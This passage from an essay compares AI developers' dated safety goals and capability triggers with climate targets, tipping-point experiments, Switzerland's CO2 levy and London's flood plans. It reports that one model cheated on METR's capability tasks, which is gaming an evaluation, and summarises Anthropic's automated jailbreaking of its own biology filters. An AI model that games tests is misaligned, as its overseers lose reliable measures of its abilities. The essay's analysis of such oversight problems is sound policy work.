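Anthropic therefore counts six of its seven closed goals as complete, a higher completion rate than the emissions targets had. But the goals vary a lot in difficulty. The two due on 1 April amounted to picking some projects and writing a report, and the company had said beforehand that it was highly confident of completing both.

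The result on the jailbreak goal is the most impressive. Anthropic pays outsiders a bounty for getting past the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. In February it promised an internal method that would match or exceed those people's collective ability, but said it was only moderately confident of success because this was a research problem. It then built an automated system and compared it with the bounty entries from April to September. Across eight questions and three generations of filters, the system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took a day or two, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

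Although Anthropic wrote the test and judged the result, the numbers are specific enough to be persuasive. But the system is meant to find weaknesses, so the public benefits only when Anthropic also fixes them.

The mock research environment was the clearest case of delay. On 5 May, ten days before the deadline, Anthropic postponed the first phase by four and a half months to move people to its broader list of security improvements. It said the broader work would do more for safety, and that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two. The postponement looks like a response to doubts about feasibility, which Anthropic disclosed openly.

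In October Anthropic reported that it had built prototype environments and made an inventory of the controls it needed, but hadn't focused on the matching physical security. Anthropic hadn't strictly missed a deadline, because the first phase required only the inventory and a preliminary analysis, but the project's description had included physical controls. Data centre security is now on the list due in July 2027. The delayed work may also have changed some minds, because Anthropic now plans to run models for users or staff in isolated environments in the near future.

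Anthropic had promised to decide within six weeks whether to follow the data-retention report with a further goal. It decided on time not to set one, saying that it had started a major project on the subject and that internal processes would drive the work well enough. That may be true, but outsiders have no date by which to judge whether the project is late.

The alignment goal is the hardest to grade. Anthropic kept Claude's constitution public and up to date, and made interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) an important part of its alignment assessments. It tested its alignment arguments against deliberately misaligned models, but less thoroughly than intended. It also ran the promised check on a sample of its training data, found nothing its existing reviews weren't already catching, and stopped doing it routinely. That decision is defensible, though the next model's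 data might be different.

A fair grade for the goal would be "partly met". Anthropic instead retired it 18 days after it fell due and said it would think about which goals work best for alignment. It retained only a promise to update the public constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version. That is looser than the February wording, which counted the 90 days from the internal update. Anthropic had made this change in July and called it a clarification. As of late November, the roadmap's alignment section had no dated goals.

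Anthropic has promised to publish either a proposal on the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to make one. The deadline, 15 January 2027, will be nearly impossible to miss because either document would meet it.

### Ambitious but achievable

A company that can move a deadline still has reasons to hurry to meet it. Missing it is publicly embarrassing, and in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* Karnofsky also points to pressure inside the company. Anyone whose decision endangers an announced goal meets resistance and may have to explain themselves to someone senior, and missing the goal will annoy leaders and show up in performance reviews.

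Karnofsky favours goals that are ambitious but achievable. He compares this to running five kilometres, which he runs faster when he chases his personal record than when he chases the world record. Anthropic's drafters therefore asked who would have to be involved in each goal and whether those people thought it was doable. They also tried to imagine situations in which they would regret the promise because the effort would have done more good elsewhere.

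Psychologists have found much the same about individuals. Sun and colleagues summarise research showing that specific and challenging goals generally improve performance, especially when people are committed to them and get feedback. The evidence for whole organisations is more mixed, because departments can have different aims and managers may care more about this year's results. Studies of carbon targets find that companies with harder targets complete more of them. But a company that is already doing well may choose a harder target because it expects to reach it, so this is weak support for Karnofsky's theory.

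Anthropic's jailbreak goal is better evidence that setting a date helps get work done. The company had a technical plan but was unsure it would succeed, and it finished nearly three months early. It might have built the same system without announcing a date, though. Karnofsky himself calls it an open question whether the roadmap will motivate work as well as the old promise to hold back models did. The penalty for missing a roadmap goal is weaker, but he is betting that more realistic goals will make up for that.

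One objection to the roadmap is that Anthropic sets the goals, revises them and assesses its own progress. The people who judge whether a goal is "achievable" also have to meet it, so they have an interest in choosing an easy one. Karnofsky accepts that choosing goals this way is incompatible with working backwards from what would keep risk low. A company with an SBTi target at least has to start from a formula set by someone else. Many large companies also pay an outsider to check their emissions data, while the roadmap has no regular equivalent.

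Karnofsky concedes that nothing in the policy forces a roadmap to be good. He relies on outsiders to compare companies' roadmaps and put pressure on the weak ones. That pressure is hard to count on, since few of the 88 admitted failures on emissions targets reached the press. Anthropic's log makes the comparison much easier, and all its full-time employees can read the unredacted roadmap, so hundreds of people would know if the public version were misleading. Still, someone has to care enough to look, and other developers have to publish roadmaps worth comparing.

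### Two earlier dates in AI

OpenAI set a far bolder dated goal in July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment*, it aimed to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligent AI within four years, and said it would dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort. In May 2024 the programme's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team, saying it would integrate the work into its wider research. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never given the team the promised 20 percent and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power.

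The four years don't end until July 2027, so OpenAI hasn't formally missed its date, but the programme as announced lasted less than a year. OpenAI set no yearly milestones for the computing power, and the public learned about the shortage only because people quit. If OpenAI had promised, say, a twentieth of its 2023 computing power each year and published the amount it delivered, anyone could have seen the shortfall.

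The fixed baseline would have weakened the promise even if OpenAI had kept it. If the company's computing power tripled every year, it would have 81 times as much after four years, and a fifth of the 2023 amount would be about 0.25% of the total. An emissions target gets harder to meet as a company grows, but this promise would have become easier to keep.

The case also casts doubt on the idea that achievable goals get met. Nobody knew whether anyone could solve alignment in four years, but OpenAI clearly had the power to hand over a share of its existing computers. If Fortune's sources were right, it didn't keep this easier part of the promise because other teams wanted the same machines.

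The deadline agreed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 was much more modest. Sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The date clearly had some effect, because Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in the first ten days of that month. A company can write a document in a few months without slowing its products down, and none of the companies would have wanted to attend the summit without one.

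Others were late or didn't publish. Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft in February, promised an updated version within three months, missed that date and published one in August. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, updated in December 2025, counted twelve developers with published safety frameworks, including Anthropic. Even if all twelve had signed at Seoul, four of the sixteen signatories had still not published one. Anyone could see who hadn't published, but the Seoul commitments set no penalty for failing to publish and didn't require late companies to explain the delay.

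## Which structure copes better with sudden change and unknown danger lines?

A capability-triggered commitment protects people only if the developer can finish the safeguard after its models reach the warning line and before they reach the danger line. Simple arithmetic shows which safeguards can be ready in time and how much that depends on the pace of AI progress.

### How long a warning lasts

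Suppose a developer could measure capability as a single number. The number doubles every d months, and the warning line is 1/k of the danger line. Models then have to improve k-fold to get from one line to the other. That takes log₂(k) doublings of d months each:

warning time = d × log₂(k)

The developer can't use all of that time. If its models cross the warning line the day after a test, it won't find out until the next test, and only then will it start on the safeguard. To be sure of finishing in time, it needs:

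time between tests + lead time ≤ d × log₂(k)

Take some invented figures. Capability doubles every four months and the warning line is a quarter of the danger line, so d and k are both 4 and the warning lasts eight months. A developer that tests every three months and needs four months to build the safeguard will finish within seven, with a month to spare. (The test itself uses up some of that month. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, one of its own evaluations typically takes at least a week or two.)

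If the safeguard takes nine months to build, the developer may need twelve months and have only eight, making the safeguard up to four months late. More frequent testing won't solve the problem, because building the safeguard alone takes longer than eight months. Without a stop clause, the public faces a dangerous model with inadequate protection during the delay. A stop clause requires the developer to hold the model back until the safeguard is ready, which means losing up to four months of sales.

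The developer could also lower the warning line. For tests every three months, the condition gives the smallest gap that works:

| Capability doubles every | 4-month safeguard | 9-month safeguard | 24-month safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold | 10-fold |
| 4 months | 3.4-fold | 8-fold | 108-fold |
| 2 months | 11-fold | 64-fold | 11,600-fold |

The figures in the last column are hardly usable as warning lines. If a developer sets its trigger at a hundredth of the danger line, its current models may well have passed the trigger already, and it would then have to start work now. So without a stop clause, a developer has to set a date for starting safeguards that have long lead times. The obvious example is protecting model weights against the strongest states, which Karnofsky thought might require a pause of years.

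The sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy shows how easy it is to leave out the lead time. A developer that tests after every fourfold increase may have only a factor of 1.5 left when it gets the result. At ninefold growth a year, it would use that up in a little over two months.

### Jumps, and what a stop clause covers

All of this assumes smooth growth. If a developer's best model is just below the warning line in the first example and its next one is six times as capable, the new model lands at about one and a half times the danger line. The developer gets no warning, and testing more often wouldn't have provided one, because no model existed between the two lines.

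After a sudden jump in capability, the developer can still test the new model before releasing it, so a stop clause can block the release. But the clause doesn't prevent theft or misuse by employees before release, or damage that a model does by itself during a test, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

To prevent harm during development, a developer needs its security and monitoring in place before the training run produces the dangerous model, so it has to forecast which runs might do so. Capability triggers were attractive partly because they seemed to make forecasts unnecessary. They come close to doing that only for harm after release, provided the developer tests well and honours the stop clause.

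### Can a date do better?

A developer can promise a safeguard by a particular month instead of waiting for a trigger. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the safeguard takes nine months to build and today's best models are at 1/32 of the danger line, five doublings away. One developer promises to have the safeguard ready in month 18. Another waits until its models reach a quarter of the danger line, and tests them every three months.

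| Capability doubles every | Models reach danger line | Dated safeguard | Triggered safeguard, at the latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | Month 40 | Month 18 (22 months early) | Month 36 (4 months early) |
| 4 months | Month 20 | Month 18 (2 months early) | Month 24 (4 months late) |
| 2 months | Month 10 | Month 18 (8 months late) | Month 18 (8 months late) |

If progress is slow, the trigger is the better choice. Both developers are ready in time, but the one using the trigger spends later and knows more about the threat when it starts to build. If progress stalled altogether, it would pay only for the tests.

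The dated plan does better in the middle row, but only because the first developer guessed the pace about right. In the last row, both plans fail by the same margin. A developer could have been ready for the danger in time only by starting within the first month, and one that had not started by then would need a stop clause.

Dates and triggers therefore don't hedge against each other's failure when progress is fast. Bad news also doesn't change a date unless somebody decides to make it earlier, and companies with emissions targets have usually moved their dates later.

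### How fast and how smooth is AI progress?

No one has a general scale for AI capability. The closest measure is METR's time horizon, which tracks how hard a task an AI agent can complete. METR times human experts on a set of software tasks, then estimates the task length at which it expects the agent to succeed half the time. If an agent has a two-hour horizon, METR expects it to succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the agent itself takes.

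In January, METR (2026) calculated that the horizon had doubled about every 197 days since the record began in 2019, and every 131 days since 2023. The second figure is about 4.3 months, close to the invented figure of four. Both trend lines are defensible, but they give different warning times for a fourfold gap. At the faster pace the warning lasts 8.6 months, so the four-month safeguard fits and the nine-month one may be over three months late. At the long-run pace the warning lasts almost 13 months and both fit.

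Forecasters have recently underestimated how fast AI is improving. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* records a prediction that the best time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after its predecessor, scored about 12 hours in February. One more doubling would reach the predicted level, with ten months left in the year. The forecaster didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because METR's suite has few very long tasks and some of the human completion times are guesses.

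The evidence that AI capabilities jump suddenly is weaker than the evidence that they grow quickly. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the results of models from 2019 to March 2025 far better than a straight line or a hyperbola. At the pace since 2023, a sixfold gain takes about eleven months. Models now often come out a few months apart, so a gain of that size in a single release, across a broad set of tasks, seems unlikely.

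Sudden change is easier to imagine in a single skill. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and fails if any of them fails. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time completes the attack about 1 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step it succeeds 12 percent of the time, and at 97 percent it succeeds more than half the time. Steady improvement on the steps therefore produces a sudden change in the danger. A developer that tests the steps separately would see this coming, but one that tests only whole attacks might see almost no sign of it until late.

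Measurement is now a bigger problem than either speed or jumps. In May METR added a notice that horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and it has no estimate for some recent models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. It also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks when METR tested it in June. The model's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

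The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. That gap equals about 20 months of progress at the recent pace, while the whole warning period in the example lasts less than nine months. A developer relying on this test alone couldn't tell whether its model was well short of the warning line or well past the danger line. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities that matter for AI research were still improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

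Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations from METR's measure make AI look far more capable than it is. Using internal figures from OpenAI and Google, Naam finds that at an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated time horizons are 33 times OpenAI's horizon on real work and 41 times Google's. A large gap is believable because real work is messier than a benchmark.

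A constant gap between benchmark results and real-world ability matters little for the timing condition. If real-world ability were always a thirty-third of the benchmark figure, the danger would arrive about five doublings later, but the warning would last just as long, because its length depends only on the ratio between the two lines and the growth rate. Slower growth would lengthen the warning. Naam does find slower growth at OpenAI between June and October, but the record covers only four months and concerns research rather than attacks.

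On present evidence, the middle row of the last table is the most realistic. Developers can probably build filters and monitoring between a well-placed warning line and the danger line. Safeguards that take nine months or more need an early start or a stop clause. Given the state of the tests, developers would be unwise to rely on knowing exactly when a model crossed the warning line.

### When nobody knows where the danger line is

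The timing condition treats k as known, but it isn't. Suppose the danger line is between 2 and 32 times the warning line, and is equally likely to fall within each doubling in that range. If capability doubles every four months, the warning lasts between 4 and 20 months. A developer that needs seven months will be in time in about four cases out of five, and one that needs twelve will be in time in half.

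A careful developer would plan for the lowest plausible danger line. Competing developers might not, since each gains by going a little further. Two economists have studied a similar problem in the laboratory.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips for a common pool. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each, and every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Players first announced a non-binding target for the group and a non-binding pledge for themselves, then decided how many chips to buy.

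When players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight groups out of ten reached it. All ten groups reached it when only the size of the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20. But when the threshold itself was uncertain, anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, the average group bought 77, about half as many as when the threshold was known. Of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold, 16 were certain to suffer the catastrophe and the other four had at least an 80 percent chance of it.

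The players' choices made sense individually. If the threshold is known and everyone else buys 15 chips, a player who holds back one chip saves €0.95 (its price less the €0.05 it would have returned) but loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by at most one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the player, or €0.20 including the return, but the chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to all ten players together, so the group should buy it even though no individual should.

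By the same reasoning, cooperation should fail when the range of uncertainty reaches about 16 chips, which is the loss divided by the net cost of a chip (15 ÷ 0.95). Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, using five ranges with ten groups for each.

| Threshold | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Players who bought at least what they had pledged |
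|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 for certain; the rest had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None for certain; one group had a 7% chance | 18% |

The break comes where the formula puts it, between a range of 10 and a range of 20. (The first and last rows match the 2012 results so closely that they probably come from the same groups, so they shouldn't count as a replication.)

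A warning line is supposed to make people change course partway through, when new information arrives. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* describes an experiment in which some groups received such information midway. Groups of six played for ten rounds. Each player started with $40 and lost 90 percent of whatever remained if the group's total contributions fell short of a threshold. In most groups, the players knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some groups learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132.

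The looser warning made no real difference. Groups that got it had a 38 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with 42 percent for groups that got no warning and 90 percent for groups that knew the threshold from the start. The tighter warning clearly raised contributions in the second half. Groups that got it had a 61 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, but with only ten groups, the improvement over no warning could be luck.

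Even after the tighter warning, only two groups in ten contributed the $132, or $22 per player, that would have made them safe. Most groups aimed for about $120, the middle of the range, which saved each player $2 but left a fifty-fifty chance of disaster. If developers behave similarly, they will set their triggers near their best guess of the danger line instead of at the cautious end.

### Do the experiments apply to companies?

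The experiments apply to the parts of a commitment that depend on rivals, mainly stop clauses and escape clauses. They fit the record fairly well there, since Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause partly because it expected no one else to follow. They don't apply to a single developer deciding on its own safeguards, because it controls its own model and doesn't need others to contribute.

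The AI case is harder than the laboratory game because one developer's model may be enough to cause the harm, whatever the others have done. In the laboratory, the players' chips are added together, so a generous player can make up for one who gives little.

The size of the loss matters too. Under the same formula, players who stood to lose €150 instead of €15 should still cooperate with an uncertainty range of up to about 158 chips, which is wider than any in the experiment. Uncertainty about a threshold therefore prevents cooperation when each player's own loss is small compared with the cost of caution, but not in general. An AI catastrophe could be enormous, but most of the harm would fall on people outside the company, and a company can't lose more than everything it has. Legal liability would help by making developers bear more of the loss, up to that limit.

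Barrett and Dannenberg draw a similar lesson for climate treaties. If the threat of environmental damage is too uncertain to deter countries, they have to create a penalty of their own, as they did in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer by restricting trade with countries outside the treaty. A government could do the same for AI without knowing where the danger line is, by defining a precise trigger and penalising any developer that passes it without safeguards. Developers would then know where the penalty starts, though the trigger may still be in the wrong place.

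A precise target alone doesn't ensure that countries will do enough to meet it. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that countries agreed in 2009 to keep warming below 2 °C and then pledged cuts too small to do it.

### How one planner would approach an unknown threshold

Even with no rivals to worry about, it isn't obvious how close to go. Lemoine and Traeger (2014), in *Watch Your Step*, modelled a single policymaker who sets climate policy for the whole world and knows that the climate may tip irreversibly at some temperature, but not which. An earlier working paper, Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, sets out the calculation. The threshold is equally likely to be at any temperature between the highest one reached so far and an upper limit, 4.27 °C of warming in the main version. The chance of tipping in the next step is then:

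(next temperature − highest so far) ÷ (4.27 − highest so far)

If the world has safely reached 1 °C, warming by another tenth of a degree carries a risk of about 3 percent. If it has safely reached 3 °C, the same tenth carries a risk of about 8 percent. The risk rises because each safe step shows that the threshold wasn't there, so it must be somewhere in the smaller range that remains. A run of safe steps is therefore a reason for more caution about the next one, though people tend to feel less cautious after a run of good luck.

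In the model, the best response is to tighten policy throughout. The strongest tipping points raise the ideal carbon tax for 2015 from about $10 to about $14 a tonne of carbon dioxide, and raise it by a larger proportion later in the century. Peak warming falls from 3.3 °C to as little as 2.8 °C.

That is less cautious than it sounds. A path that peaks at 2.8 °C still has a 58 percent chance of crossing the threshold, down from 73 percent, counting from 2005 and on the model's own assumptions. The policymaker accepts those odds because, in this model, tipping is expensive but survivable, and cutting emissions faster is also expensive. The same odds would be unacceptable for a risk that might kill a large part of humanity.

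The risk per step also rises only if there is an upper limit on where the danger line could lie. For carbon dioxide, there are physical reasons to think that a tipping point, if there is one, lies within a few degrees of warming. No one knows of a comparable limit for AI capability. If the danger line is equally likely to lie in any future doubling of capability, with no upper limit, safe steps don't make the next one more dangerous.

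The shape of the policy does carry over to AI. When the location of a threshold is unknown, every step towards it adds some risk, so it makes sense to slow down throughout. A dated emissions pathway already works this way. A capability trigger doesn't, because it requires nothing extra of developers until they reach the warning line, and then requires a great deal. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a limit on the pace of capability growth, which some developers have proposed but none has adopted.

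Lemoine and Traeger (2016), in *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes*, model three climate tipping points, each of which can change the probability of the others. In AI, the obvious candidate for the first tipping point is models taking over much of AI research. If that happened, the doubling time d could shrink, which would shorten every other warning at the same time.

Liski and Salanié (2019), in *Tipping points, delays, and the control of catastrophes*, object to the assumption that a safe step is known to be safe at once. Their example is a skater who may hear the ice crack some time before it gives way. If harm follows a crossing only after a delay, a planner who has seen no disaster can't be sure of not having caused one, especially after a period of rapid change. The best plan may then be to advance, wait, and advance again. (Delay can also encourage recklessness, since people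 discount harm that comes later.)

AI harm often has such a delay, because someone who gets dangerous advice still needs months to use it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its latest model is past the danger line, and harm from such a model takes a year to appear on average. After a year without harm, the chance falls to about 8 percent. After two and a half months, the gap between the two Claude models, it is still about 17 percent. A developer that releases models at that rate learns very little from seeing no harm before the next release.

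### Climate plans face sudden risks too

Climate policy relies on dated targets even though the climate may change abruptly. More than 200 scientists warned of 26 possible tipping points in a 2023 report, according to Scientific American. One is the collapse of the Atlantic currents that carry heat northwards. Estimates of the warming that would cause it range from 1.4 °C to 8 °C.

A dated pathway gives some protection against all of these, because lower emissions reduce the chance of crossing any temperature threshold, even if no one knows where it lies. The protection is weakest when a company or country falls behind, because making up the missed cuts later won't restore an ice sheet that collapsed in the meantime.

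Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues argue in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2025, first published online in December 2024) that climate plans wouldn't be better if they referred to the thresholds directly. They make three main objections. The term "tipping point" covers too many different things, some of them neither abrupt nor irreversible. Fear of a distant and uncertain collapse attracts attention but isn't known to produce action. And the thresholds are too uncertain to serve as targets.

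The last complaint applies to the Atlantic currents, whose estimated threshold range of 1.4 °C to 8 °C extends 70 percent either side of its midpoint. In the experiment with mid-game warnings, even 30 percent was too wide to help. There may also be no single threshold, because in at least some climate models the currents collapse in one run and survive in another with identical emissions.

Kopp and colleagues also worry that people mistake policy targets for physical thresholds. Journalists and some scientists have written of "the 1.5 °C tipping point", although 1.5 °C is a target that governments negotiated. If warming passes 1.5 °C and nothing dramatic happens, people may trust the next warning less.

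Tim Lenton, a climate scientist who helped to popularise the idea of tipping points, told Grist by email that they are real and well established, and that the paper might leave readers thinking they don't exist. In Lenton's experience, the term helps people understand the risk. Lenton also thought the paper misrepresented efforts to define it clearly. Kopp told Grist that "tipping point" is a choice of framing, and would prefer something like "potential surprises".

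The two sides disagree less about the climate than this suggests. Kopp and colleagues want planners to prepare for abrupt changes of unknown likelihood. *Reflecting on the science of climate tipping points* (Stocker, Jones and colleagues, 2025), which Lenton co-wrote, acknowledges that scientists and the public see the subject differently. It notes that abrupt changes of this kind have happened before, for example when the Atlantic circulation weakened repeatedly during the last ice age. The two sides disagree mostly about whether naming a threshold helps anyone decide what to do.

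Kopp and colleagues argue that tipping points are useful in governance only if people can specify what they would do "if, and only if," they knew that one was about to be crossed. By that test, a trigger for most climate tipping points would add little to a dated plan, because the response would be either to cut emissions faster, which is already the right thing to do, or to try something drastic such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth.

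Capability thresholds suit AI better than climate because some expensive, specific safeguards are worth adding only if a model has a particular capability. For example, biology filters that even experts can't bypass make sense for a model that could coach a novice, but not for one that knows no biology. A threshold is therefore worth naming even when its position is uncertain. This argument is weaker for safeguards a developer will eventually need whatever the tests find, such as strong security for model weights. These are more like emissions cuts, because waiting for a trigger only delays the start.

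## Where have dates and triggers already been combined?

A plan for AI probably needs dates for the safeguards with long lead times and triggers for the others. Governments and central banks have been combining the two for almost twenty years, with mixed results.

### A tax that rises when emissions don't fall fast enough

Switzerland charges a levy on fossil fuels used for heating, such as heating oil and natural gas. For years the levy had a timetable of possible increases. Each had a fixed date but took effect only if emissions from these fuels had been too high in an earlier year.

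The levy itself was due to start in January 2008 unless emissions in 2006 were at least 6 percent below their 1990 level. They were only 4.6 percent below it, according to the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *CO2 levy on heating fuels to be introduced as of January 2008*, so the government introduced a levy of 12 Swiss francs per tonne of carbon dioxide. The Swiss Confederation's *Federal Act of 23 December 2011 on the Reduction of CO2 Emissions* (2011) set a basic rate of 36 francs and let the government raise it to as much as 120 if the country missed its interim targets. The Confederation's *Ordinance of 30 November 2012 for the Reduction of CO2 Emissions* (2012) set a schedule for those increases, with every threshold given as a share of 1990 emissions.

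| Date of increase | Year tested | Rule | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2008 | 2006 | 12 francs if above 94% | 95.4%, so the levy began at 12 |
| January 2014 | 2012 | 60 francs if above 79% | Rose from 36 to 60 |
| January 2016 | 2014 | 72 francs if above 76%, 84 if above 78% | Rose from 60 to 84 |
| January 2018 | 2016 | 96 francs if above 73%, 120 if above 76% | 75.2%, so it rose from 84 to 96 |
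| January 2022 | 2020 | 120 francs if above 67% | 69%, so it rose from 96 to 120 |

For 2016 and 2018, the levy was set to rise less if emissions missed the target narrowly than if they missed it by a wide margin. Année politique suisse's *Erreichung der Reduktionsziele des Kyoto-Protokolls* records that emissions in 2016 were 24.8 percent below the 1990 level, against a target of 27 percent. If the cut had been less than 24 percent, the levy would have risen straight to 120 francs.

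Emissions fall in a mild winter even if nobody tries to cut them, so officials adjusted the figures for temperature and sunshine before comparing them with the levy's thresholds, as the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *CO2 statistics* explains. They don't adjust the figures when judging whether the country has met its climate targets. This seems right, because the levy was meant to respond to people's behaviour, but the effect on the climate depends on the actual tonnes emitted.

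When the government announced the rise to 84 francs, the business lobby economiesuisse objected to a penalty that fell on everyone. Its *Bund erhöht CO2-Abgabe, obwohl die (Wirtschaft ihre Aufgaben gemacht hat)* (2015) complained that more than 3,000 companies had already cut their emissions by over 25 percent, against a goal of 20. The complaint has some merit, although the levy softens the problem. Two thirds of the revenue goes back to the public and businesses regardless of how much fuel they use, according to the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *CO2 levy*, so a company that burns little can get back more than it pays.

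One taxpayer went to court over the levy's rise from 36 to 60 francs. The judges had to decide whether the government had the authority to make the rule, whether the rule was retroactive and whether the emissions statistics were sound (Swiss Federal Administrative Court, 2015). The taxpayer lost, and the Federal Supreme Court agreed with that judgment in September 2016 (Swiss Federal Administrative Court, 2017). By then the levy had already gone up again. An automatic rule can still end up in court, but this case was only about legality and statistics, and the government didn't have to win a new political argument for each increase.

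The mechanism was slow. Emissions from 2016 appeared in statistics in July 2017 and raised the levy in January 2018, a year after 2016 had ended. A year's delay hardly matters for carbon dioxide, but AI time horizons double almost three times in a year at the pace METR has measured since 2023.

The levy's automatic increases also ended in 2022, when it reached its legal maximum after emissions in 2020 had come in 31 percent below the 1990 level instead of the required 33, as Swissinfo's *Swiss narrowly miss CO2 emission targets* reported. After a referendum in June 2021, the Swiss Federal Council proposed leaving the rate at 120 francs, and it is still there. Current law provides for no further increase, so missing a target no longer raises the levy. Emissions from these fuels fell a long way between 2006 and 2020, and the levy presumably helped. But Switzerland missed the mark at all five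 checks in the table, so its experience is better evidence that a government can carry out an automatic penalty than that the penalty gets targets met.

### An offer that depended on other countries

In 2007 EU leaders promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 20 percent below the 1990 level by 2020, whatever other countries did. They would raise the cut to 30 percent as part of a global agreement if other developed countries committed themselves to "comparable emission reductions" and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately, according to the wording given to Ireland's parliament (Oireachtas 2007).

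The unconditional part became law by the end of 2008, according to EUbusiness. The conditional part never took effect. The EU offered it at the Copenhagen climate summit in December 2009, but no other major industrialised power matched it, as Terra Daily's *EU cools rhetoric on deeper unilateral emissions cuts* reports. A month later the EU was preparing to repeat both parts in a letter to the UN. Insurance Journal's *European Union Maintains Current Carbon Emissions Offer* (2010) quotes the draft.

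In slides from 2010, Van Ierland put numbers on the vague words "comparable" and "adequately". Other developed countries would have to cut their emissions by 25 to 40 percent, and developing countries would have to keep theirs 15 to 30 percent below the path they were otherwise on. Van Ierland also called for an international and comprehensive agreement, and concluded that the conditions hadn't been met.

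That conclusion was probably fair. *Sharing developed countries' post-2012 greenhouse gas emission reductions based on comparable efforts*, by the Dutch government research agency PBL, compared the pledges on offer with several ways of sharing the effort. It found that the developed countries' combined pledges fell short of the 25 to 40 percent range, and that the draft US legislation was weaker than the country's calculated share. Only the EU's higher pledge was just in line with a comparable effort, so by that test its unconditional 20 percent wasn't enough either.

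This exposes a weakness in promises of this form. Suppose two countries each promise a 20 percent cut, and 30 percent if the other promises 30. They would keep their word by both cutting either 20 or 30 percent, but the promises themselves give neither country a reason to commit to 30 first. Anthropic's promise to match its rivals if all of them can show that they are safe has much the same problem.

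The EU could have moved to 30 percent anyway or relaxed its conditions, and some people wanted it to. CAN Europe (2009), a network of climate campaigners, argued that the 20 percent target would take "virtually no effort" and that it made no sense for the EU to wait for countries that were doing more. The recession, higher energy prices and better energy efficiency had also made the target cheaper to meet. But the governments that would have to pay for a deeper cut would also decide whether to make it. Marini (2010), in *30% reduction of emissions must remain as a condition*, reports that most environment ministers first insisted on an assessment of other countries' commitments and a study of how 30 percent would affect the EU. Before the UN talks in Durban the following year, the EU's lead negotiator said that relaxing the conditions was "politically not on the cards", according to Eco-Business'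 *EU 30 pct CO2 cut still on offer for climate talks*.

The EU offered to raise its 2020 target if there was a global agreement, but Climate Policy Info Hub notes that none was reached in time. The EU therefore kept the lower target, which had a date but no such condition. A better design might have tied the higher target to something the EU could measure itself, such as the falling cost of meeting the lower one.

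### Counting back from the water level

The closest match to an AI safeguard with a long lead time is Thames Estuary 2100, the Environment Agency's plan for the future of London's flood defences. These include the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates that close against high tides, and walls and banks along the river. The plan protects 1.42 million people and £321 billion of residential property, according to the agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*.

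Building a new barrier takes decades, so the agency can't wait until the sea is too high for the old one. It also doesn't want to build too early or choose the wrong design. It therefore estimates when the water will reach the level that the present defences can't handle, and counts back:

latest start = year the water reaches the limit − lead time

On current projections, a replacement or upgrade for the barrier has to be working by 2070, and the agency plans to choose one by 2040. Every five years the agency reviews new sea level projections and a list of indicators, including the number of homes at risk and the condition of the defences. Every ten years it updates the plan and can change the dates.

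They moved a good deal in the first full update, which the agency published in April 2023. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the changes:

| Task | Plan of 2012 | Plan of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade defences upstream of the barrier | By 2065 | By 2050 |
| Choose the barrier's long-term future | By 2050 | By 2040 |
| Upgrade defences downstream | By 2040, with 5 years for planning | By 2040, with 10 to 15 years for planning |

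Start dates moved closer here both because the danger is arriving sooner and because the work will take longer. The Environment Agency attributed the need for earlier milestones to accelerating sea level rise. Downstream, the deadline stayed the same, but the agency raised its estimate of how long planning would take. Planning that could once have begun in 2035 now has to begin between 2025 and 2030, without counting any time for construction.

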